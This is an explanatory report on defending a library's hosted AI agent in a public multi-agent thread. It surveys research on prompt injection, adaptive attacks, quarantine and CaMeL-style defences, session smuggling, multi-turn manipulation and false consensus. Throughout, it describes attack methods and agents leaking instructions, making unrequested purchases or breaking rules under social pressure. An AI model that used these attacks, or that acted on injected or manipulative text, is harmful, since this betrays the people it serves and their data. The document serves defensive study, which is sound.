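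If the library's agent passes work to other agents, its requests can go in a circle. For example, it might ask a second library for the missing copies of the novel, the second might ask a third, and the third might ask the first. Each library sees only the libraries it deals with directly, so none can detect the circle unless the request carries an identifier that all three preserve. A limit on how many times a request can be passed on is easier to apply, but it also fails if a faulty agent resets the counter.

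A check for circles also doesn't help with reply loops, because two agents taking turns form a circle in any normal conversation. The library can't forbid that, so it has to limit how long the conversation goes on.

### Giving one agent the chair

The limits so far apply to each message as it arrives. The Open Floor Protocol works somewhat like the chairperson of a public meeting, who decides who speaks next. The Open Voice Interoperability Initiative, a Linux Foundation project, develops the protocol for conversations among agents from different makers. *Open Voice Interoperability Initiative Releases Open Floor Protocol 1.1.0* (Dahl, 2026) announced on 23 January that several agents could now join one conversation. Its example has a human user with four invited agents, including a content moderator and one that checks the others for false statements.

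*AI Multi-Agent Interoperability Extension for Managing Multiparty Conversations* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. An agent called the *convener* decides who may speak, and a component called the *floor manager* passes on messages and enforces the convener's decisions. The floor manager can be ordinary software that makes no decisions itself. *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend* (2026) lists the four messages the protocol uses for turns: `requestFloor`, `grantFloor`, `yieldFloor` and `revokeFloor`.

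If the library used this protocol, the reading group's agent would first ask for the floor. It could give a reason and say how urgent its question is. The convener would consider the request alongside the others and the state of the conversation, then grant the floor and limit what the agent may contribute. The agent would ask about the novel and yield the floor. If it started advertising instead, the convener could revoke the floor. The design also calls for ways to mute or eject unruly participants.

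Losing the floor affects only one conversation. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed format in which agents report their state, tracks floor states separately for each conversation, so an agent that has left one may still take part in others. To exclude an agent from all the library's threads, the library also has to block the agent's key or account.

A convener can limit the total number of messages regardless of how many accounts an attacker has. If only one participant speaks at a time and each turn lasts at least 30 seconds, the thread can't have more than 120 turns an hour. But the attacker can still take most of them. If 88 hostile accounts and 10 honest visitors all ask to speak, and the convener chooses among them at random, the attacker gets about 90% of the turns.

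Gosmar, Coin and colleagues want every agent to have a chance to contribute, but they let whoever builds the convener decide how it chooses among them. Stated urgency is a poor guide, because an attacker can call every message urgent. If the convener uses a language model to read the stated reasons, an attacker can also put a prompt injection in a reason and reach the model before getting the floor. A fixed rule that ignores the reasons avoids this. For example, the convener could alternate between newcomers and visitors with a good record, so that the attacker's 88 new accounts would compete for only half the turns.

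### One message may be enough

Flooding the thread takes many messages, but an attacker may be able to steer the hosted agent with only one. Suppose each hostile message independently has a 1% chance of getting past the library's other defences. The chance that at least one of *N* messages succeeds is then 1 − 0.99^*N*, which is about 5% for five messages, 30% for 35, and nearly 100% for 3,080. A tight limit on messages therefore lowers the attacker's chances and gives the staff time to notice failed attempts, but it does not make the first message less likely to succeed.

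The first message's chance of success may also be much higher than 1%, because an attacker can rehearse it privately, where the library's limits don't apply.

Gosmar and Dahl point out that a single hostile message in a shared conversation can spread to many participants and affect what they do later. A rate limit counts that message once, however many agents read it. If the reading group's agent unknowingly included an injection in its question about the novel, the message would use only one of the agent's five permits.

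## Keeping untrusted messages away from the agent's instructions and powers

Suppose the reading group's question about the eight novels contains an injection and has passed all the earlier checks. The person who planted the injection wants the library's agent to email a false notice to the staff, reveal a question another resident asked in confidence, and tell everyone in the thread that the library will close in March.

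### Marking the visitor's text

The simplest protection is to show the model which text comes from outside. In *spotlighting*, the harness puts markers around the visitor's message or encodes all of it so that it looks different from other text, and the standing instructions tell the model to treat the message only as information. *Prompt sandwiching* repeats the trusted task after the outside text, so the model is less likely to lose track of the task.

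Labels also help the model tell speakers apart, which A2A's two roles can't do. Crabtalk's manual *Multi-agent* describes a system that lets a guest agent speak in another agent's conversation and puts a tag with the guest's name before each of its messages. The software also gives guests no tools and rejects any tool call a guest makes. This restriction is stronger than the tag because it works even if the model ignores the tag. The library would also have to delete any imitation tags from visitors' messages, or a visitor could pose as the librarian.

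Marking untrusted text takes almost no extra work, but it doesn't guarantee protection because the model still processes the hostile text together with its instructions. Marking can still look very effective in a test. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested spotlighting and sandwiching on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks while some of the data they read contains injections. The benchmark's own static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time.

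The researchers then tried adaptive attacks. A language model rewrote an injection, the software tested each version on the defended agent, and the most promising versions became the starting point for the next round. This raised the attacks' success rate above 95% against both defences. In a competition, over 500 participants found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. One attack that beat sandwiching presented the malicious task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted, so repeating the user's task doesn't help against it.

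### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences and beat most of them in over 90% of cases, although the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero. Their attacks succeeded 96% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, compared with 2% for fixed attacks. Four of the defences were detectors, separate models that classify a text as safe or hostile. Three of these failed over 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time.

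A defence called MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from an injection. The adaptive attack beat MELON in 76% of cases without knowledge of how it works, and in 95% once the attacker knew the design.

These figures show that a determined attacker can beat the defences, but they don't measure how often a library would suffer a successful attack. The researchers gave themselves plenty of computing power and could see a detector's confidence score after each attempt, while a visitor to the library's thread would see only the published reply. The researchers still consider detectors worth having against unsophisticated attacks.

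Models have improved since then. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report that attacks carried over from a large public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They suspected that these low rates made the models look safer than they were, so they built a harder test.

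It has 100 scenarios. In one, an agent books a tutoring session, and an injection in the booking tool's result tries to make it record somebody's vital signs with an unrelated health tool. The injected goal is deliberately harmless, because a model may refuse a plainly malicious order only because it recognises the harm, and still follow a stranger's other instructions. The attacker is a swarm of AI agents, divided into teams, that share notes and can look up the best attempts so far.

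The strongest version of this attacker found injections that worked even on the most robust models, and every model resisted less as the attacker became more capable. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, resisted very little despite doing well on ordinary benchmarks. The researchers had switched off the protections that surround the Gemini models, so the test measures the models rather than Google's products. The test's harmless goals make it relevant to the library, whose agent emails staff as part of its job. A model that checks only for obvious harm is unlikely to refuse an injected instruction to send such an email.

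Adaptive attacks can also succeed with few queries to a language model. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports a test of ten defences against such an attack. Five of the ten had stopped almost all the fixed attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but the adaptive attack got past four of those five. The exception was Progent, which uses ordinary software to limit what an agent may do with its tools.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes another attempt to break Progent. Standard attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time, and an attack written specially for Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. The result is encouraging, but the evidence is thin because it comes from one handmade attack on one weak model, and according to the paper, the attack may simply have been poor. Still, it suggests that the library should rely less on persuading the model to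 behave and more on limits enforced by the surrounding software.

### A model that reads the message but has no tools

In the *dual-model pattern*, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, a quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted text so that the privileged model, which has the tools, never reads it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) explains that the privileged model can handle the quarantined model's results by name, without reading them.

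In its strict form, this would be of little use to the library. The hosted agent would know that a message had arrived but not whether it was about a loan or the opening hours, so it couldn't decide what to do. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, relax the rule. Their quarantined model may pass on whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a list written in advance, but no free text. For the reading group's message, the library could use these four values:

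| Value | What the library allows | This message |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of request | One of four choices | Loan |
| Book | The number of a record in the catalogue | 20417 |
| Copies | A whole number from 1 to 20 | 8 |
| Month | A whole number from 1 to 12 | 3 |

The book title needs an extra step because it is free text, so an attacker could put an injection in its place. The quarantined model gives the title to ordinary software, which looks it up and passes on only the record number. If the library doesn't own the book, the software can put the title on a form for a librarian without showing it to the hosted agent.

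The injection can still take over the quarantined model, but it can only change these four values. The result might be an order for 20 copies of the wrong book. The injection can't write a notice to the staff, and it can't reach the confidential question as long as the quarantined model has no access to stored conversations.

With 50,000 books in the catalogue, the table allows 4 × 50,000 × 20 × 12 = 48 million combinations. That is about 26 bits of information, less than four characters of ordinary text. Jacob and colleagues also limit the length of any list of values, because a long enough list of harmless values could spell out a message.

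They built three agents this way, including one that resembles a hosted agent in conversation. It arranges meetings by emailing another person's agent until the two agree on a time. The researchers made up 200 calendars for 100 pairs of people and had the other agent try to extract private details from the user's calendar. In the protected version, the quarantined model passes on only time slots from a fixed list, the privileged agent chooses which slots to offer, and a separate model drafts the reply from those slots.

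Attack success fell to zero for all three agents. The researchers used an injection they had written beforehand, but the result depends more on the design than on that attack, because no text from the other side reaches the privileged model. Jacob and colleagues describe the protected agents' usefulness as "strong, non-trivial", which could still mean a considerable loss.

A message loses whatever the types can't express. If a visitor asked which novel would suit a group that found the last one too bleak, the table above would reduce the question to a kind of request and a book. Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) argue in *Twin Agent* that fixed formats often make agents much less useful and that developers have to design new ones for each task.

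Their own design lets the quarantined agent send short hints in ordinary language, up to a length limit. Its security depends on the observation that injections need to be fairly long to work on the newest models. Longer hints make the agent more useful but give an attacker more room, so the operator can adjust the limit, and a detector also checks each hint. However, nobody can guarantee that short injections will keep failing as attackers improve. Even a five-word hint can contain a false closing date, which is a further problem for a public thread.

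### A program fixed in advance

An attacker may be able to corrupt the data the privileged model passes along, even if that model never reads hostile text. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send some notes to a colleague whose address is in an email. If an injection makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead, the assistant will still take the right steps in the right order, but it will send the notes to the attacker.

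CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), addresses this. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, before anything untrusted arrives.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When a step needs information from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model.
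3. The interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code inspects the tags and allows or refuses the call.

In the example, a policy could refuse to send private notes to an address that isn't among their permitted readers.

CaMeL trusts the user's request, and this is where the library has to depart from it. The library's "user" is a stranger's agent. If a model wrote the program from the visitor's message, the injection would arrive in the one place that the design assumes is safe. The staff can instead write one program for each kind of request. A simplified program for loans might look like this:

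```
request = read_without_tools(message)
record = find_in_catalogue(request.title)
free = count_free_copies(record, request.month)
if free < request.copies:
    email_staff(record, request.copies - free)
publish_answer(record, free)
```

The injection can raise the number of copies until the program emails the staff, but it can't add a step that opens stored conversations or sends a notice in its own words. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this guarantee *control-flow integrity*, meaning that untrusted data may influence which of the planned branches the program takes but can't create a new one. The tags add a second layer of protection. If they mark the confidential question as readable only by the resident and the staff, a policy on `publish_answer` can refuse any value that came from it.

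CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule about the whole program, such as "a librarian approves every request before any email goes out". Nikolaou and colleagues add a check that traces every path through the program before it runs. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs. The library would need to run the check only when staff changed a program.

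The guarantee also depends on the interpreter having no bugs. Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss a flaw that other researchers found in CaMeL's interpreter. If an untrusted condition decides whether the program changes a value, that value can still keep its trusted label.

Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness vary. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured a larger loss on AssetOpsBench, in which a coordinating agent and four specialists carry out industrial maintenance tasks. Across 112 tasks and five models, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The average loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

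Most of the failures arose because the program's steps had to be fixed before anyone had seen the data. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected can take an extra step, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the program provides for it. In some cases, a specialist couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the program continued as usual. Similarly, if the catalogue holds only the large-print edition, the library's loan program will count those copies unless a librarian added a check.

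### When the text reaches another agent

Suppose the library has only five copies and asks another library's agent for the remaining three. The second agent normally treats what it receives as a request from its user. If the first library includes the visitor's words in that request, the second agent receives them as instructions, even though the first library handled them as untrusted.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*. In their demonstration, a coordinating agent, a database agent and a notification agent each ran CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague, and the database contained an injection. The first two agents behaved correctly. The coordinator then put the summary, which included the injection, into its instruction to the notification agent. That agent's privileged model treated the injection as part of the instruction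 and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

The researchers also proved that if agents can call other agents, at least one of their tools returns untrusted data, and users can freely combine the steps, then some request will let untrusted data control an agent, even if every agent is secure by itself.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The instructions may not depend on any tool's output, and the receiving agent's privileged model never reads the data. They compared the designs on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attack cases for each model.

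| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past CaMeL on the individual agents was a case of boundary laundering. The extra protection reduced usefulness by only another 3.2 points on average on AssetOpsBench. But the tests used the benchmark's fixed attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any protection. The researchers warn against reading that as immunity to adaptive attacks.

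The two libraries could use the same idea. An A2A message can contain several typed parts, so the first library could send a fixed instruction in one part and the title in another. The second library would have to agree to keep the parts separate, because the first can't control how the second's server handles them.

A public thread is harder to protect than the systems Multi-CaMeL covers, in which agents form a tree and each takes orders from one parent. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave to future work systems where agents talk as equals, share stored state or pass information in circles. In a thread with a dozen visiting agents, the agents do all three.

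### Why quarantine can't protect what the agent says

In the loan program, the library decides the wording of the answer, so the worst an attacker can do to readers is make the agent announce how many copies the library has of the wrong book. The false closing date never appears because no step in the program could publish it.

That protection disappears if a model reads the question and writes the answer. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* describes an agent that plans its steps before it reads a calendar. The agent will email the right person, but an injection in the calendar can still change what the email says. Jacob and colleagues do not count inputs that merely mislead the model among the attacks they try to stop.

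An assistant that tidies files can often do its work without reading them closely, but an agent in a conversation has to base its reply on the question. The operator can therefore limit how much of the question affects the answer, but can't remove its influence entirely.

| How the library produces a reply | What a hostile message can change | What honest visitors lose |
|---|---|---|
| The program fills values into fixed sentences | Which sentence and which values appear | Any answer the staff didn't foresee |
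| A model writes the reply from typed values | The same values, and perhaps the emphasis | Anything the types can't express |
| A model without tools or private data reads the question and writes freely | Anything in the reply | Help that needs an action or a personal record |

The last design keeps the staff email and the confidential question safe, and the agent could still recommend a less bleak novel. But it could also tell everyone in the thread that the library will close in March. The library might use fixed sentences for its opening hours, since an error there would send people to the library when it is closed, and let a model write freely about books.

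Most injection tests count forbidden tool calls, so they provide little evidence about this risk. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) is more relevant because it describes attacks on a system that answers medical questions. In 100 cases using Qwen3.8-27B, an attacker who could rewrite the hostile text up to five times succeeded in 54–84% of cases without a defence and in 27–35% with one.

The defence includes a step that labels the parts of the input. One attack on this step presented a recommendation as a medical finding so that the labeller would treat it as an observation. An attacker can do the same in the library's thread by stating the false closing date as news. Separating commands from data doesn't remove this statement, because it contains no command.

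### Checking the reply before publication

The library can also inspect the finished reply. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of nine defence set-ups against more than 20,000 attacks, in which an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from a model's instructions over hundreds of rounds. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked every secret. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 did so within ten rounds.

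The successful set-up used ordinary code to check each reply before delivery, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This kind of check works best when the operator knows exactly what must not appear. The library, for example, could block its staff addresses and the text of its standing instructions. But a filter for exact text would miss a secret that the model had translated or paraphrased, so keeping the secret out of the model's input is still safer.

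Software can check some claims as well. If a reply mentions a date or an hour, the software can compare it with the library's calendar and hold the reply if they disagree. This would probably catch the false closing date. It wouldn't catch a reply that praises a particular bookshop, because there is no record to compare it with. A second model could look for such replies, but the attacker would then only need to write a message that produces a reply both models accept.

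An operator should also decide what happens when a reply fails a check. Explaining which rule the reply broke would help an attacker improve the next attempt, much as the detectors' scores helped Nasr and colleagues. A neutral notice that a librarian will answer later reveals less.

### Messages that act later

A hostile message remains in the thread after the agent has answered it. If the harness shows the model the last ten turns each time, the model rereads the injection on every turn until it falls outside that window. Each reading gives the injection another chance to work, just as another hostile message would. Leaving posts under review out of the model's input reduces this risk.

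Long-term memory can preserve the injection for much longer, even if the harness stores only a summary of the discussion. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent can carry a false premise forward indefinitely after its source is gone, and that an attacker can alter an agent's memory in small steps that are hard to notice. A test may miss these effects if it scores only the model's next turn after it reads an injection, as Kurakin and colleagues' test does.

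The library can quarantine memory much as it quarantines messages. It can store typed values, such as the group's usual number of copies, instead of sentences. Where it does need sentences, each note should record the visitor and post it came from. Crabtalk keeps the speaker's name even when it condenses old messages for the archive.

A summary should be trusted no more than the text it summarizes, because a model that reads an injection can copy it into neutral-looking prose. Nikolaou and colleagues treat a value in a program that is derived from several sources as only as trustworthy as the least trusted of them. By the same rule, a note that combines the catalogue with a visitor's claim should be trusted only as much as the visitor's claim.

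The harness should then load a visitor's notes only into conversations with that visitor. If the library later removes the hostile post, it can use the recorded source to find and delete every note that came from that post. Expiry dates limit the damage from notes that nobody recognises as hostile. These rules make the agent less helpful, because it can't use information from one visitor to answer another until a librarian has confirmed it.

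### Addresses that the agent opens

A visitor can attach a file to an A2A message by giving its web address. If the library's agent opens the address, the request comes from inside the library's network, where some machines may respond without requiring a password. Agent-side request forgery, one of the attacks in A2ASecBench, exploits this.

Li and colleagues placed a marker string on an internal resource and counted the attack as successful if the attacker received the string. Without screening, the attack succeeded in every trial. When the NeMo Guardrails toolkit screened users' requests, it still succeeded in 37% of trials in travel, 23% in healthcare and 48% in finance. The toolkit worked better against this attack than against the others they tried it on, probably because an internal address often has a recognisable form.

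They suggest telling the agent in its standing instructions to reject internal addresses. Adaptive attackers have beaten that sort of instruction so often that the library should put the rule in code. An *allow-list*, a list of the only sites the agent may contact, works like this:

1. The software accepts an address only if it uses an encrypted connection and its domain is on the list.
2. It looks up the numerical network address behind the domain and refuses any that belongs to a private network. It then connects to that same numerical address, so that a second lookup can't lead elsewhere.
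3. If the site redirects the request, the software checks the new address from the beginning.
4. It sends no passwords or cookies, and it stops if the file is too large or too slow.

The file is still untrusted text even when it comes from an approved site, because many sites publish what strangers upload, so it should go to the quarantined model. An allow-list also shuts out honest visitors whose files are hosted elsewhere, but the library can mostly avoid this by asking visitors to put their questions in the message.

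A web request can also leak data, because the address can contain private text that the receiving site records. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers stop their agents from automatically opening any address that isn't in a public index. This blocks addresses that an attacker has made up to carry someone's data. An allow-list is stricter, since most indexed sites won't be on it.

### Files and scripts in the published thread

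A file can also harm the people who open it. In artifact-triggered script injection, a script in a hostile agent's document could act on a website as the user who opened the document, or read what that user sees there. Li and colleagues' attack succeeded in every trial without the guardrail, and with it still succeeded in 94% of trials in travel, 93% in healthcare and 91% in finance.

A test counted as a success when a file containing a marked test script reached the user's agent, whether or not any browser ran the script. The figures therefore show that the agents passed such files on without removing the script. The number of readers harmed would depend on how the website displays the file.

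The operator controls that last step. In *safe rendering*, the website converts a message into a form that a browser can display but not run. It replaces characters that could begin a script with codes that display those characters on the page, and it keeps only a few kinds of formatting, such as paragraphs and lists. The library can also send browsers a policy that forbids all scripts except the library's own, in case the conversion misses something. If the library publishes attachments, it should serve them from a separate domain, where a script couldn't use a reader's library login.

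Images can leak information even without scripts. Browsers load them automatically, so an attacker who hosted an image on their own server would learn the network address of everyone who opened the thread. If an injection had made the agent write private text into the image's URL, the reader's browser would send the attacker that text too. The library can leave out remote images and show the full destination of every link.

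The same conversion has to apply to visitors' posts, since the thread publishes questions as well as replies. The conversion protects people's browsers but not visiting agents, because the danger to agents is in a post's wording. The software should at least remove invisible characters before storing a post, so that a librarian who approves it reads the same text as the agents that collect it.

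## Manipulation over the course of a conversation

Suppose the reading group's agent learns that the library has only five copies of the novel and asks where the group could buy the other three. A local bookseller wants the library's agent to name his shop, so he sends his own agent into the thread. His agent mentions that the shop has the novel in stock, asks whether the library likes to support local businesses, and comes back the next day with another question, but it never tells the library's agent to do anything.

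These messages contain no command, so an injection filter doesn't detect them. Quarantine keeps them away from the staff email, but an agent that discusses bookshops has to read what visitors write about bookshops. The bookseller can steer the agent towards his shop over many turns, claim the backing of someone important, send several agents that agree with each other, or write something that other visitors' agents will repeat.

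### Steering over many turns

A hosted agent's earlier replies influence its later ones. If the library's agent has already agreed that residents should support local shops, and then that a shop in the town centre is the most convenient, naming the bookseller's shop is a small step. Each question is ordinary on its own, so checking messages one at a time doesn't reveal the manipulation.

*Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) reports that ten-turn conversations drew answers with the highest harm grade from Claude 4 Sonnet on 2.86% of test requests and from DeepSeek-V3 on 90%. Direct requests drew such answers at most 4.28% of the time.

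An attacker can also open a new conversation after each failure and use what it learned from the last one. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured how much this helps. The attacker, a language model, had up to 15 rounds to make a defending model break a rule, such as keeping a password secret. After each round, it saw the defender's reply and whether the attempt had worked. The defender began every round with no memory of the earlier ones. Three models each played both roles in 21 scenarios, for 945 contests in total.

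| Defending model | Attacks that succeeded in round 1 | Attacks that succeeded within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

All three models would have looked nearly safe in a test that stopped after one round, and the attackers' success rate was still rising at round 15. Luck could explain some of the increase, since 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once about 14% of the time. But in three of the scenarios, attackers were also learning from their earlier attempts. Those that could see them won 13 of 36 contests, compared with none of 36 for those that couldn't.

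Successful sequences of messages were mostly specific to one model. When Jain and colleagues replayed them, the sequences worked again in 67% of trials against the same model but in only 12% against a different one. The bookseller would therefore benefit from knowing which model the library uses.

An attacker in the library's thread has much the same opportunity, because he can read every reply and try again. But he wouldn't get a score after each attempt, and the models in the test had no tools to misuse. Eleven of the 21 scenarios were also indirect injections, so the results are better evidence about the effect of persistence than about persuasion without commands.

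If the harness clears the conversation after each question, the agent can't build on concessions it made earlier, but in a smaller test by Jain and colleagues, losing the history made the defending models weaker. The attacker won 31 of 54 contests against models with no memory and 17 of 54 against models that remembered the earlier rounds. When the instructions were adapted to a continuing conversation, the attacker won 8 of 54. Memory probably helps because a model that can see earlier failed attempts has more reason to distrust the next one.

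That test used one attacking model and three scenarios, so it doesn't show that memory always helps, but it does make a fresh context hard to recommend by itself. The library could instead show the answering model only the current question and have a separate model check the visitor's whole history for repeated attempts. Jain and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

### When the other agent prolongs the exchange

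An A2A agent can keep a conversation going by asking for more input. *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of the protocol, points out that these requests can repeat without limit.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed how a hostile agent could abuse a continuing A2A session. In one demonstration, a user asked a financial assistant for market news, and the assistant passed the request to a research agent that an attacker controlled. Before delivering the news, the research agent asked a series of harmless-looking questions. The assistant's answers revealed its standing instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation. In another demonstration, the research agent got the assistant to buy ten shares that the user had not asked for.

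Unit 42 calls this *agent session smuggling* because the extra exchanges take place between a genuine request and a genuine answer. In an ordinary chat window, the user would see only the news summary. The team gives no success rates for its two demonstrations and had not seen the attack used in practice.

The attacker in these demonstrations is the agent that answers, which in the thread is normally the library's own. Visitors would therefore be at risk if someone took over the library's agent, and the library would be at risk when its agent asks another library for the three missing copies. The thread offers some protection because the attacker's questions would appear on the page, where a reader might wonder why a request for a novel had led to questions about staff addresses. But an exchange between the two libraries' agents would be as hidden as the one in the demonstration.

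Palo Alto Networks recommends that a person confirm, outside the conversation, any sensitive action. The software pauses and asks for approval through a phone notification or a fixed part of the screen, where the model can't change the wording. The company also suggests *context grounding*, in which the software records the purpose of the original request and ends the session if the other agent's messages drift from that purpose.

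It reports no test of either remedy. Confirmation should work well for emails and loans, since a librarian can refuse them however persuasive the conversation was. But no librarian could approve every sentence the agent writes. Context grounding would probably catch the questions about staff addresses, but it wouldn't catch the bookseller, whose messages are all about books, and it might cut off an honest visitor who changed the subject.

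### Persuasion and false authority from another agent

The bookseller's agent might write that the town council recommends his shop. The library's agent can't verify this from the text, and models often give weight to a claim of authority without checking it.

Some researchers suspect that models trust other agents more than they trust people. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues asked 18 models to run malware. Seventeen did so at least once when the request came in a user's prompt, and all 18 did when it came from another agent.

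The difference is due to one version of Llama 4. Lupinacci and colleagues also counted a model as vulnerable if a single attempt out of as many as 18 succeeded, so their count doesn't show whether some models gave way more often than others. The agent that received the other agent's request was meant to carry out its caller's instructions, so it may have obeyed because of its role. The library's agent has no such duty towards its visitors, so the experiment is weak evidence of how it would treat them.

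*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives some evidence that the sender's identity matters less than one might expect. Across 16 models, agents were about equally likely to act on a request that invoked authority, whoever the named sender was. For example, agents acted on about 40% of these requests when the named sender was a member of the user's family or household.

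The effect of authority and social pressure depends heavily on the model. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested 12 models as a purchasing assistant in a simulated company chat. The assistant's instructions included an environmental regulation that required certified suppliers for large purchases, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 for an order that cost $2,800 elsewhere. When the order was plainly worded and there was no other pressure, most models always followed the regulation. Once the experiment added fines, managers' demands, employees' claims of an exception or news of what other agents had got away with, compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across the models.

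These figures may overstate the library's risk, because an agent has more reason to listen to an employee in a company chat than to a stranger in a library's thread. The regulation also existed only as text in the model's instructions, and no software blocked forbidden purchases.

Telling the model which source to prefer can help against false authority. In one of Jain and colleagues' scenarios, an author tries to get a paper accepted by inserting forged changes to the reviewers' scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the forgery in 26 of 60 contests, GPT-5.4 in one and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. The researchers then added a paragraph telling the models to trust the original task over later additions that contradicted it. In a separate set of contests spread across the three models, the forger won 13 of 45 without the paragraph and none of 45 with it. Across six scenarios, the paragraph reduced successful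 attacks from 110 of 270 to 70 of 270, but it made no difference when the attacker was trying to get a password.

The bookseller can also simply argue his case. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes the experiment closest to a public thread, with 4,400 simulated runs of a social feed. Each run used one of four models for all of its 18 to 42 agents, which posted, commented and reposted for ten rounds. One agent argued for a policy statement, and after each round the software measured how much the others agreed with the statement.

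Between 69% and 83% of the agents moved noticeably towards the persuader in the four sparser networks, where each agent followed relatively few others, compared with 22–52% in the densest network. When a rival argued the opposite side, the agents' average views ended much closer to the model's answer without any discussion.

The agents had no facts to look up, and the software had assigned their starting opinions, so some may have dropped a view they had never held firmly. The four models tested, from the GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 families, are also old. Still, the effect of a rival suggests that the harness could help protect the library's agent by showing it a list of all the shops in town before it answers a question about bookshops. A librarian who read only the thread might not notice that the agent had been swayed, because the agents in the study whose views shifted rarely said so in their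 posts.

### Agreement produced by several accounts

If three agents recommend the same shop, the library's agent may take this as three independent opinions. But one bookseller could be behind all three. This is a Sybil attack, and it costs little where accounts are free. In *Lessons from Moltbook*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tran (2026) warns that one operator can make a view look widely held faster than anyone can verify who holds it.

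Agents can also produce a false consensus without an attacker. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes how one agent's error can gain strength as others repeat it, even if none of them was confident in it at the start. Each agent that agrees adds to the pressure on those that haven't.

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) measured this pressure in 12 open-weight models. They asked each model questions from nine sets, ranging from comparing the lengths of lines to logic puzzles, and showed it the same wrong answer from seven other participants. They varied the labels on those participants and counted how often the model switched from the answer it had reached alone to the wrong one.

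| Label on the seven participants | How often models adopted their wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None | 13.3% |
| AI assistants | 17.4% |
| Human participants | 11.8% |
| The model's own colour group | 16.4% |
| The other colour group | 4.2% |
| The model's own family, such as Llama | 16.4% |
| Another model family | 6.9% |

One small model, Llama-3.2-3B, raises the average considerably. It adopted the unlabelled participants' answer 40.8% of the time, while none of the other 11 exceeded 16.9%.

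The models followed AI participants more often than human ones, which is better evidence of a preference for other AIs than the malware experiment provides. But the colour groups had an even larger effect, although they were meaningless. An attacker could exploit this by having his agents describe themselves as the same kind of agent as the library's. The harness could remove such descriptions before the model reads the thread.

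*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) found much higher rates, with 55–65% of agents in groups of 10 to 40 going along with a view they privately opposed. However, the agents had been told to share their thoughts "while fitting in", so the result partly measures how well they followed instructions.

One honest visitor who contradicts the bookseller's agents may not be enough to protect the library's agent. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments with people, a single ally who gave the correct answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Soffer and colleagues did not find this effect in models. When the majority shared the model's label, a correct participant with the same label barely changed conformity, and one with the other group's label raised it from 16.7% to 21.4%.

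Reasoning before answering helped much more, halving the rate for unlabelled participants from 13.3% to 6.7% and removing most of the effect of the labels. The library can do this immediately, though longer reasoning makes every answer more expensive. It may also help less with bookshops than with these questions, which each had one correct answer that the model could work out on its own.

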